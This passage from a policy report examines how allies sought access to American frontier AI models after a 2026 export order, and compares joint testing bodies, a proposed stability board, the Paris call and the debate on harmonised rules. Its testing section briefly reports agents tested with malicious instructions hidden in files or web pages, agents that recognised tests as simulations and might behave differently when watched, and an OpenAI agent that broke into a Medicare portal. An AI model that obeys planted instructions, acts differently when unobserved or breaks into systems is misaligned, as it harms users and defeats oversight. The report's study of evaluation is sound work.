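The middle column lists more diplomacy than policy. *The News International* also reported in June that French and German intelligence agencies were partnering with European companies, but governments rarely arrange such contracts in a week, so these partnerships had probably also begun before the order. Bitter rightly counts InvestAI and PROQCIMA, a French quantum computing programme from 2024, among the steps G7 members have taken towards independence, but the June order did not cause either.

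The EU's package is the largest of these plans. The European Commission presented it nine days before the order, and its four parts cover chips, open-source software, digital technology in energy, and cloud and AI services, according to DigiconAsia. The last part, the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, would set four levels of sovereignty for cloud and AI infrastructure. Member states would have to assess the risk of disruption to cloud-based public services, for example by an American president ordering a company to stop supplying them.

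Meyers (2026), in *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?*, observed that the package does more to reduce risk than to build on European strengths. Von der Leyen said it aimed to make sure "nobody has a kill switch" over critical infrastructure. Heiber (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce, who quoted her remark, objected that the package would make it hard for American companies to handle sensitive work. ICLE's *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall* argued that Europe could lose the best models in the areas where quality matters most. This objection is serious for cyber defence, where a weaker model may miss a flaw that an attacker finds. It matters less for routine records, and a system with four levels could in principle treat the two differently.

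Many of the proposal's measures are not due to take effect until after Trump leaves office, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, so Europe would still be exposed for the rest of his term. The package makes more sense as protection against any future American government.

European officials have not tried to break with the United States. Viola presented digital sovereignty as a basis for trusted cooperation but warned that American limits on frontier models could harden Europe's position (Dinzeo 2026, *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break*). *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (Saran 2026) argues that the British government cannot rely on allies and should do more to fund start-ups and build its own technology. *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open* (Ballesteros and Lundblad 2026)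 similarly argues that Europe's future choices depend on the capacity it builds now. Even a government that intends to keep buying American models can bargain better if it has an alternative.

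## Trusted-partner access to American models

Under *trusted-partner access*, the United States would give a standing assurance that named countries, agencies or companies may use its most advanced AI models if they meet conditions such as security checks. G7 delegates discussed the idea at Evian in June 2026. By early December, nobody had published a scheme, and no ally was known to have a binding assurance.

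### What an assurance would add

To use a closed model, an ally needs permission from Washington and a developer willing to supply the model. Existing arrangements don't secure both.

| Arrangement | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Licence exception | Exporters may supply certain items to certain countries without an individual licence | Developers need not sell, and officials can rewrite the exception |
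| Commercial contract | The developer agrees to supply the customer | An export order overrides it |
| Security alliance | Governments agree to defend each other or share intelligence | It usually covers no particular software |
| Trusted-partner access | Washington agrees not to cut off partners that meet the conditions | The developer must still agree to supply them |

Foreign members of Project Glasswing lost access to Mythos 5 even though they had agreements with Anthropic and several of their countries belonged to NATO.

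American officials also use "trusted partner" in a narrower sense, for organisations that get access to covered models before the public does under the executive order of 2 June. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as among the most sought-after in corporate America, although outsiders did not know how to qualify. Allies mainly want assurance that they won't lose access to a model after its release.

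### The 2025 ranking of countries

The Biden administration's framework of January 2025, which also created the control on model weights (4E091), put 18 trusted partners in a top tier. Ten were EU members (France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland), and the other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The tier included every G7 member except the United States.

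| Tier | Advanced chips | Closed model weights |
|---|---|---|
| The 18 partners | No national cap | An exception for companies based in these countries |
| Most other countries | About 50,000 H100-class chips per country up to 2027, with further allowances for approved operators | Licence generally needed |
| Countries under an American arms embargo | Licences generally refused | Licences generally refused |

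The ranking would also have limited where top-tier companies could build. A French cloud company with the broadest approval would have had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and the 18 partners, and could have put no more than 7% in any one country outside them. If it had 100,000 chips, it could have installed at most 7,000 in Poland.

Poland and the three Baltic states, all NATO allies, were among the 17 EU members outside the top tier. On the day the rule came out, the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič objected that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits. They called it an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". Virkkunen used almost the same words 17 months later, after the order against Anthropic, and added that Europe would "remain a trusted partner", according to The Star's *EU tech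 chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, also attacked the chip rule.

The Trump administration dropped the framework before companies had to comply, so its caps never kept chips from an ally. The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". A year later, the department shut out both Britain and Bulgaria, so neither ally ranked below the other.

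### What delegates discussed at Evian

Most of what is known about the Evian proposal comes from anonymous sources. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) cites three diplomatic sources. One said delegates had discussed the proposal mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, another said the partners could be countries or companies, and a third expected no statement. The Financial Times had reported the story first, writing that Lutnick had discussed the proposal with European diplomats, according to Newsquawk's *The US and Europe have discussed creating a “trusted partner” scheme*. These accounts do not establish who first suggested the proposal or what partners would have had to do in return.

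American officials gave different signals. While Lutnick was discussing the idea, another official told the New York Post that exempting any country would be "completely illogical", according to *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) in the conservative outlet Human Events. Perhaps Lutnick meant a later scheme and his colleague was ruling out an immediate exemption. In a statement carried in The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, the White House mentioned contact with allies but neither confirmed nor denied the plan.

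The best evidence on the record is *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (Macron, 2026). Macron said the leaders had discussed frontier models with the American administration, and that the need to keep these models from authoritarian regimes could not justify "a lack of cooperation between democracies". He described the planned platform for common standards as something "we have agreed upon", and expected ministers to finalise the work in September. But he did not mention trusted partners in his opening remarks, and none of the nine leaders' texts he listed contained a promise of access to a model.

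### From June to December

During the summit, officials indicated that any relaxation was more likely to be global than to favour Britain, City AM reported. The final step, the withdrawal on 30 June, did apply to every country. It did not protect allies from another order, because the Commerce Department kept its power to restrict access, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) pointed out.

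The EU sought a more durable arrangement. Virkkunen raised access with the administration in June, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*, and an EU delegation went to Washington to plan a regular dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Axios that European legislation was "not up for negotiation".

On 7 July the European Commission presented its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The plan contains nine measures, including on model evaluation and access to frontier systems, but no new legislation, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. Euronews judged that Brussels had little to offer beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access. That is fair, since the EU cannot override an American export order.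 In September Virkkunen said the EU was working on a blueprint for pre-release testing and trusted-partner access and discussing it with the G7, according to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026).

Washington appears to have tightened its control over who gets access. In July it launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house for information about software flaws. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cited CNBC's sources as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the partners in their cybersecurity programmes. A White House official denied that the government approved releases and said participation was voluntary. If the sources are right, Washington already has the means to run a trusted-partner scheme, but allies have no say in it.

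Britain's own access to American models proved to be informal. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers to stop giving new models to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) because it thought American authorities should test them first. Kommersant dates the request to late September and links it to Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic had launched that model on 1 September without AISI's tests, so either the request came earlier or the company had another reason. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the administration had changed its mind. Developers may now share models with AISI before release, but they don't have to.

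Later international texts, including the chair's statement from the G7 digital ministers' October meeting, added no assurance of access. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, published on 9 November 2026, describes advanced AI that is "widely available to all" as a shared interest, but this does not commit any supplier to provide it.

A week later the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, part of the Pax Silica supply-chain alliance. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists Japan and the United Kingdom among the signatories. Germany and the European Commission were expected to follow within days, the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times. Canada, France and Italy were in neither group. The declaration provides for five working groups on protecting sensitive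 technology and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Protecting technology from China is a likely condition of trusted-partner access, so the signatories may be taking on part of that obligation before Washington has offered them access.

### Selling American AI abroad

The American AI Exports Program promotes sales to allies. According to MeriTalk, companies form consortia and propose packages of hardware, models, software, applications and standards, and the Commerce Department's trade agency selects some to promote worldwide. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, called the product a "trusted, sovereign AI stack", as reported in Axios' *U.S. kicks off push to sell AI abroad* (2026).

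The department accepted proposals from companies to sell American models abroad between 1 April and 30 June 2026 (US International Trade Administration, 2026). During that period, Lutnick issued an order that stopped Anthropic from supplying two such models. He withdrew it on 30 June, when applications closed.

A foreign buyer in the programme gets a supplier and perhaps better financing, but the supplier would still have to obey an "is informed" letter. However, a package that puts servers and model weights in the buyer's own country would be harder to switch off than hosted access, because the machines would keep running at first even if Washington forbade updates and repairs.

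Bilateral technology deals are no firmer. In October 2025, the United States made arrangements with Japan and South Korea on AI exports and supply chains, but many of the agreements from that round of diplomacy were non-binding, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). The United Kingdom signed a similar memorandum in September 2025, but the United States paused work on it that December during a trade dispute.

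### Questions a scheme would have to settle

Whether to grant access by country or by user depends on the model. For a restricted model such as Mythos 5, officials could approve a German cybersecurity agency and a French hospital group separately. Approving each user is precise, but it takes time, and an official can quietly revoke an approval. No government can vet the millions of accounts that may use a public model such as Fable 5. It makes more sense to admit whole countries and have the developer check the identity of unusually heavy users, since a trusted country can still contain a front company.

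The security conditions would depend on where the model weights are stored. For a hosted model, they would mostly cover who may log in, how long the developer keeps records, and how quickly partners report a jailbreak. A partner that stored weights would also need secure buildings and vetted staff. Either kind of partner could test models in return, as AISI does, if Washington agreed to take the results into account.

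Some conditions could be hard for a foreign government to accept. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned companies seeking trusted-partner status under the executive order that officials might ask them to disclose sensitive information and keep working with the government. If a German agency had to report every flaw that Mythos found in its ministries' networks, it would be giving American intelligence services a list of ways to break into those networks.

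Advance notice of a cut-off matters as much as the promise itself. In the previous section's invented example, the American model was worth 100 a year, the substitute 70, and a year with a sudden cut-off −200. With enough notice for an orderly switch, a year with a cut-off would be worth about 70. The American model would then be worth 100 − 30*p* on average, where *p* is the chance of a cut-off. That is more than the substitute's 70 whenever *p* is below 100%. An ally with enough notice could therefore rely on the American model even if it expected to lose it one day, as long as a substitute was on the market.

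Washington would not agree to wait months while criminals used a new jailbreak. It could keep the right to suspend access immediately for a short fixed period, say 14 days, if it showed its evidence to the partners' security agencies. After that it would have to restore access or start a longer notice period. The June order lasted 18 days, so it would have passed a 14-day limit.

The EU complicates decisions about whom to admit. A scheme limited to G7 countries would include France, Germany and Italy but leave out the other 24 EU members. Treating the EU as one partner would admit all 27, including any government that Washington distrusted. Officials could instead admit particular agencies. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is based in Athens, and Greece was outside the top tier in 2025. Admitting ENISA would let it use a restricted model to help defend the whole bloc without giving every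 Greek company access. For publicly sold models, treating the EU as one partner is probably the only workable choice, because goods, services and workers move freely within it.

### The AUKUS exemption

AUKUS, a security partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in September 2021, includes such a scheme for weapons. Since September 2024, approved companies and agencies in the three countries have been able to exchange much military technology without individual American licences. The exemption took effect almost three years after the partnership was announced, even though the three countries already shared intelligence through the Five Eyes.

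Congress required the State Department to certify first that the two allies' export controls were comparable to America's. Australia changed its law to qualify, and made it an offence to pass some controlled technology to certain foreigners inside Australia without a permit. The offence resembles the American rule on deemed exports, which British and EU law generally lack. If Congress set the same test for AI models, European governments might have to introduce nationality checks that fit badly with their discrimination law.

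The exemption also has a list of excluded technologies, including much missile technology, which still need a licence. An AI scheme would probably have a similar list, and the first entries would be the newest models with strong hacking ability, which allied security agencies want most.

There is little evidence on the exemption's results. The Australian government expected it to cover more than 70% of the American defence exports to Australia that had needed licences under the arms rules. It also expected to issue about 900 fewer Australian permits a year, for exports worth A$5 billion. These forecasts estimated how much trade would qualify, but not how much faster joint projects would go. An earlier attempt gives reason for caution. The United States signed defence trade treaties with Australia and the United Kingdom in 2007, but companies made little use of them, partly because of long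 lists of exclusions and heavy paperwork.

Canada lost part of such a privilege in 1999, when the State Department abruptly narrowed the country's long-standing exemption from the American arms rules over fears that technology was leaking to other countries. The department restored most of the exemption in 2001, after Canada agreed to screen the people who handle controlled goods. Canada regained access by fixing a specific problem, but an ally could not have done that in June 2026 because the weakness was in Anthropic's safeguards.

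### Would it unite allies or divide them?

A good scheme could give the G7 a way to penalize violations, which its voluntary codes lack. If continued access depended on agreed tests and safeguards, a government that let its own companies ignore them could lose that access, even if it had no frontier developer. If the United States broke its promise of access, partners could stop sharing test results or look for other suppliers. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that including partners would mean "applying similar standards" instead of having controls imposed on them. According to The National, European diplomats at Evian argued that if Washington didn't want China to catch up, it should exchange innovations with partners it trusted.

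On the other hand, a list of trusted governments can offend those left off it. The 2025 framework offended Brussels before it had stopped any shipments. Excluded countries can also turn to other suppliers. Stan (2026), in *China pitches free AI for the developing world*, reported that China's top diplomat was calling for a global AI cooperation organisation while the G7 was debating access to American models. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable 5 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web.

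The scheme could also strain relations among its members. A government that fears losing its place may hesitate to fine an American developer or publish an embarrassing test result. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that governments were already hedging: they would join Pax Silica and work with American suppliers where they could, and "build around what we can't".

The case for unity is stronger if any country that meets published criteria can count on access than if officials in Washington decide who gets it at their own discretion, as Lutnick did on 26 June. In September the White House did not plan to publish even its framework for reviewing models before release, so an ally that wanted to qualify would not have known what to prepare for.

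## Other bodies for joint testing and rules

Governments and companies have set up or proposed several bodies outside the G7 that could test frontier models or write common rules for them. Only one, a network of government testing institutes, has tested any models, and none can order a developer to withhold a model.

| | Who belongs | What it may decide | Who pays | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
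| Evaluation network | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | How to run joint tests | Members cover their own work | Three joint tests |
| Technology stability board, proposed by Canada | Not settled | Canada wants it to evaluate models before release | Not settled | Nothing yet |
| US-led coalition, proposed by company chiefs | The United States and partners, without China | Common standards and terms of access | Not settled | Nothing yet |
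| Paris call | Nine governments and nine companies on 10 November 2026 | Nothing jointly; signatories make voluntary promises | No common budget | One declaration |

### The evaluation network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government bodies that test AI. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy therefore take part only through the EU.

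The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) still used the old name in July 2025, but the members had dropped it by January 2026. Britain had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and the United States had renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network's new name is a fair description of its work, since its members compare ways of measuring models and don't decide together which models are safe enough to release.

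The network has no legal powers and appears to have no common budget for testing. The UK AI Security Institute describes the joint tests as a way to refine best practices.

| Test | Who ran it | What they tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on maths, reading and 14 languages | Institutes' scores differed by up to 9 points |
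| Second, February 2025 | Led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom | How well models follow safety rules in different languages | About 99% safe answers in the best cases |
| Third, July 2025, on leaks and fraud | Singapore, with graders from the other participants | Two models working as agents, on 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Safe behaviour in 46% and 23% of tasks on average |
| Third, July 2025, on hacking | United Kingdom, EU, Australia | Two open models on 119 tasks | Most test settings made little difference |

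The United States helped run the first test. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) does not list it among the participants in the second, and it was not a participant in the third, though that group used an American version of one set of hacking tasks. Without the United States, the network can still improve its testing methods, but it loses the government with the most influence over frontier developers.

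Its wider membership brings skills that the G7 lacks. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, and native speakers checked translations into languages such as Kiswahili and Telugu. Smaller groups also work together between the joint tests. In January 2026 South Korea and Singapore finished a test of whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office work, described in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026).

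None of the three exercises was meant to decide whether a developer could release a model. In 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested unreleased models, including one from Anthropic, but they arranged those tests directly with the developers.

### Whether two institutes get the same answer

Two institutes can get comparable results for the same model if they share their code, score answers in the same way and put the same effort into drawing out the model's best performance. Using the same questions is not enough. The best evidence is the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), which compares three institutes' scores for Llama-3.1.

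| Institute | School maths problems | Reading test |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, then 96.2% after corrections | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

For the maths problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore at first counted 10.1% of the answers as wrong, and the United States 3.6%. The institutes then exchanged code, read each other's records, and found that they had extracted the final answers differently and set different limits on the model's reasoning. After they corrected this, Singapore's result was within 0.2 points of the American one. The British score was still 1.6 points below the American, slightly more than the two institutes' stated margins of error combined.

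The gap on the reading test had another cause. The test includes some questions with no answer in the text, to check whether a model makes things up. Neither team made a mistake, but the American team scored 9.4 points higher than the British team because it wrote more detailed instructions, spent longer improving them and asked the model to reason first.

This would matter a great deal if a score had legal consequences. If the G7 agreed to withhold any model scoring 80 or more on a hacking test, and the institutes' results differed as much as they did for reading, the United States would withhold a model that Britain and Singapore would let the developer release. For dangerous abilities, the highest score is probably the best guide, because attackers will also look for the instructions that work best.

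In the third exercise, the British, EU and Australian institutes agreed on a common setup for the hacking tasks and then changed one setting at a time. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, found that the choice of task set mattered most. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect, and more randomness in the model's output lowered the success rate of only one of the two models. Small departures from an agreed setup may therefore do little harm.

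But the main statistical analysis compared settings and models, not institutes, so it can't show how closely the three institutes agreed. Both models also scored poorly on the harder task set, so a bad setting couldn't lower their scores much.

Results also depend on how testers count repeated attempts. On the easier set, one model solved 57% of the tasks on some attempts but not others, and the second model did so on 49%. If a model solves a task one time in five, an institute that reports the average success rate will put it at 20%, while one that reports the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts will put it at 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Both figures are correct, but the second is more useful to a bank whose attacker can keep trying.

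The tests on leaks and fraud provide less evidence about agreement between institutes, because Singapore ran the main tests alone. But they show how hard it is to grade an agent's safety. Some tasks asked the agent directly to do something harmful, and others hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page. In a third group, an innocent request could go wrong, for example because two people had the same name. Human graders sometimes disagreed about whether the agent had behaved safely. For instance, they had to decide whether the agent should be allowed to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

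Two AI models also graded the results. One disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The AI graders were usually more lenient than the humans. If one country used AI graders and another used humans, the same model could look considerably safer in the first.

Differences between languages are also hard to interpret. Each institute graded its own languages, so a gap between French and Japanese results may partly reflect differences between the graders. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, chance alone could move a result by about eight percentage points either way. A few agents identified their environment as a simulation, and they might behave differently when the consequences are real.

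### Canada's technology stability board

In mid-September 2026 Mark Carney, who chaired the Financial Stability Board (FSB) from 2011 to 2018, said that a global "technology stability" body modelled on the FSB would make sense. Karadeglija reported that Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed AI safety with other G20 countries on 18 September and raised the proposed body with G7 counterparts four days later. Solomon wanted it to evaluate AI models before their release.

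The G7 digital ministers came closest to a collective answer on 20 October, but they considered only an optional group to coordinate existing work. Britain could help Canada more in 2027, when Britain takes over the G20 presidency. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told Macron that AI would be at the top of the presidency's agenda and that Britain would try to advance international AI standards, according to 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). The summary does not mention Carney's board.

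The G20 created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the financial crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and territories and the EU, including China and Russia. It works by consensus and can't fine a bank or overrule a government. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, hosts its small secretariat in Basel and provides most of its funding.

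Members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) agree on a standard, put it into their own laws, then review one another's progress and publish the findings. In November 2015, for example, the FSB set a minimum for the shares and debt that the largest banks must hold to absorb losses if they fail. For most of these banks, the minimum was 16% of risk-weighted assets from 2019 and 18% from 2022. American and European authorities wrote the requirement into binding rules. A government that ignores such a standard risks a critical public review, and its banks may have to pay more to borrow or face restrictions abroad.

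The FSB model suits AI less well than it suits banking. Bank regulators already had legal powers when they joined the FSB, while among G7 members only the EU can order a frontier model off the market. Large banks are spread across many countries, so each government wants the others to control theirs. But nearly all frontier AI developers are in the United States, which leaves the other G7 members with few companies they could restrain in exchange for American restraint. Speed is also a problem, because banks had more than three years to meet the 2015 standard, while a frontier model may be out of date within months.

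Solomon also wants his board to evaluate models itself, whereas the FSB leaves the examination of individual banks to national supervisors. Evaluating models would require expert testers, a lot of computing power and access to unreleased models. A board more like the FSB would be cheaper and more realistic. It could set the tests and limits, the institutes in the evaluation network could run the tests, and members could review one another's work. Stopping a release would still require national laws.

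### The coalition that company chiefs proposed

At a closed lunch with G7 leaders on 17 June, the last day of the Evian summit, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei wanted countries to leave China out and cooperate on "structured access" to frontier models, trade in chips, and issues raised by the use of AI in hacking, bioterrorism and intelligence.

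Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", analyse risks impartially and help governments cooperate. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) counts him among the supporters of an American-led coalition, but Constantin treats his proposal separately. Constantin's account fits Altman's published words better, since they mention neither American leadership nor the exclusion of China.

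The evidence for the other two men's remarks is weaker because it comes from anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC, whereas OpenAI briefed reporters on Altman's. Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could take a leading role in setting standards, but he declined to comment publicly. The lunch produced no binding commitments.

Each company had something to gain. For Anthropic, an agreement on structured access could have brought back the foreign customers it had just lost. Excluding China would hurt developers that Anthropic and OpenAI accuse of copying their models, and that compete with them on price. Google would benefit from easier trade in chips, because it designs its own. A single testing standard would save all three companies repeated work. They could also afford expensive tests more easily than Mistral or Cohere, whose chief executives were also at the lunch.

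These interests don't make the proposals wrong, and serious tests could delay the same companies' releases. The weak point is American leadership, because a US-led coalition would leave control over access with the government that had just cut off its allies, unless the coalition also gave them some assurance of access. PYMNTS compared the idea to "a kind of NATO for AI". NATO's members, including the United States, have a treaty obligation to help one another, but no comparable American duty to supply models appears in the accounts of the lunch.

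### The Paris call of 9 November

Macron brought together about 50 government leaders, company heads and researchers on 9 November, most of them by video. Several signed a declaration called the Paris call for AI safety and security, which contains three groups of promises, on evaluation, responsibility and information sharing. The full text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

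| Subject | What signatories promised or accepted | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | To build a common framework for evaluating models and managing risks, with common technical standards, tools and methods | Any deadline, or a common limit on risk |
| Publication | To publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Who decides what is sensitive, and who runs the repository |
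| Safety standards | To comply strictly with standards that national authorities set or recognise, under their oversight and with independent evaluation | What happens in countries without such standards |
| Disclosure | Developers will disclose models' abilities, limitations and known risks, and support outside evaluation "where appropriate" | How much access outside evaluators get |
| Shutdown | Developers will build in ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use | When they must use them |
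| Open weights | Developers acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards, and the benefits of open models | Any specific safeguard |
| Company governance | Developers will work on clear responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight; they accept the importance of constant monitoring, internal attack tests and protection for their own researchers | Any minimum standard |
| Liability | Governments recognise that the law should make clear who answers for large-scale harm, including across borders | Whether they will legislate |
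| Incidents | All signatories will work on reporting, information sharing and early warning | Deadlines, and whether to create a joint mechanism |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer secure, confidential channels | How these will work across borders |

The framework covers misuse for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control over a model. The signatories want to use existing bodies, and they name the evaluation network as one that could make results easier to compare. Since the institutes already know how to find out why scores differ, they are the obvious choice to design the standard format. The format should record the instructions, the number of attempts and the scoring method, or the published results may look comparable when they are not.

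The promise on shutdowns is the strongest, because it applies before a model goes on sale. It would have covered the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal, though a shutdown mechanism helps only if someone notices the problem. The promise to share information about serious incidents is weaker, because it has no deadline.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the call was too weak. That criticism is fair on enforcement, since the signatories agreed on no penalties or shared risk limits. Like the Hiroshima reports, the call could still help outsiders hold companies to their commitments. It is easier to show that a company lacks a shutdown mechanism than that it has failed to "work towards" something.

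The list of signatories grew quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada first listed six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By 10 November the Dutch government's list also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, which raised the number of G7 countries from two to four. Germany, Italy, the United States and the EU were not on it.

The Dutch list named nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list had a tenth, Sakana AI of Japan, and also included four civil society groups, among them LawZero, the AI safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Canadian text also differs slightly from the Élysée and Dutch versions in omitting verification from the areas that need quick results.

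US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but his government did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta or China. The absent G7 governments' reasons for staying out are not documented, though the American absence fits Trump's rejection in September of calls for countries to rein in AI together.

American companies have therefore made promises to allied governments without their own government joining in. These promises are weakest where Washington might object, because developers will support outside evaluation only in line with "existing practices and arrangements". If Washington asked a company to keep a model from a foreign institute, the company could probably comply without breaking its promise.

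### The United Nations and China

The United Nations (UN) is the broadest option, since its work on AI is open to all 193 member states. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence but can't set rules for developers. The Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, also held a meeting on AI on 23 September 2026.

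In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. China presents it as open to other countries and stresses developing countries' access to AI. This appeals to governments outside the G7, but hosting the headquarters would give China some of the influence that the company chiefs want for the United States.

A body's membership matters more for making rules than for testing. Any institute can download an open-weight model, including a Chinese one, and test it without permission, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did with Llama. Institutes need the developer's help to test a closed model before release, and they can't make a Chinese company test its model before publishing the weights unless China agrees.

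## The case against harmonised rules, and the replies

Critics of common AI rules make six main arguments. All six count against harmonisation, in which every government adopts the same limit on risk. Three also count against mutual recognition, in which a government accepts a model because another government has approved it. None is a good reason for governments to withhold test results from one another.

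| Argument | Does it also tell against mutual recognition? |
|---|---|
| The science of evaluation is too young to fix in a rule | Yes: a government that accepts another's result also accepts its errors |
| Different rules let countries learn from one another | Mostly no: each country keeps its own rule |
| Consensus strips a text of content | No: two willing governments are enough |
| A common rule favours the strongest state and the largest firms | Yes: American approval could become the only one that counts |
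| A club of rich democracies lacks legitimacy and leaves out China | Mostly no: members speak only for themselves |
| No government will give up its power to stop a dangerous model | Yes: accepting another's approval means giving up the last word |

### Tests that may soon be out of date

Stimson Center's *AI Regulation* argues that the United States may benefit from having no comprehensive AI law, because an inflexible one could leave people unprotected from new risks. The same reasoning applies to an international limit on models' test scores. Nobody yet knows how well these scores predict real harm, models change every few months, and a rule that seven governments have signed is hard to amend, so the G7 could end up enforcing a test that no longer measures the danger.

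The first two premises are sound. American and British testers, for instance, got reading scores 9 points apart for the same model. The third depends on what governments put in the rules. They can agree on how to run and report a test without setting a pass mark, and let the agreement expire after two years unless they renew it. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from common standards in nanotechnology, environmental data, telecommunications and the internet, one of which is to establish definitions and measurement standards early. A young science needs these more than an old one, because researchers who measure differently can't tell whose method is better.

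The argument is stronger against mutual recognition. If Japan admits a model because it passed a British safety test, a flaw in that test could let an unsafe model into Japan. Japan could check the result by repeating a sample of the tasks. But until institutes reliably get the same results, Japan should use a foreign result as evidence and make its own decision.

### Learning from different rules

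Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, developed this argument about banking. Regulators will make mistakes, because they can't foresee how a fast-changing industry will develop. If every country has the same rule, a mistake does damage everywhere at once, and nobody finds out what would have worked better. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, quotes her as saying that harmonisation "impedes the acquisition of information" about which rules are effective.

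Her main evidence is the Basel accords, which bank supervisors from a few rich countries began in 1988 to secure "international convergence" (quoted in Global Network for Advanced Management, 2015). They agreed that a bank's capital, the money that absorbs its losses, should be at least 8% of its assets, weighted by risk. Under the first accord, a bank needed €8 million of capital for €100 million of company loans, but only €4 million for the same amount of home mortgages. Under Basel II, from 2004, €100 million of top-rated mortgage securities could require as little as €1.6 million. Banks in many countries therefore had the same reason to buy those securities, many of which collapsed in 2007 and 2008. Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, concluded that when harmonised rules lead banks into strategies that fail, the damage spreads worldwide.

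Harmonisation was only part of the problem. According to the economics network IDEAs, the supervisors had also given limited attention to the size of banks and the links between them. A purely national rule could have had the same gap. The accords also let countries set stricter rules. Canada capped its banks' total assets relative to their capital, whatever the risk weights, and none of its big banks failed. American commercial banks had a similar limit, so the cap can't fully explain Canada's result, but the supervisors learned from this national difference within a common framework and included a version of the cap in Basel III. Romano's *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* would keep the accords but add a procedure that let countries depart from them while others assessed the effects.

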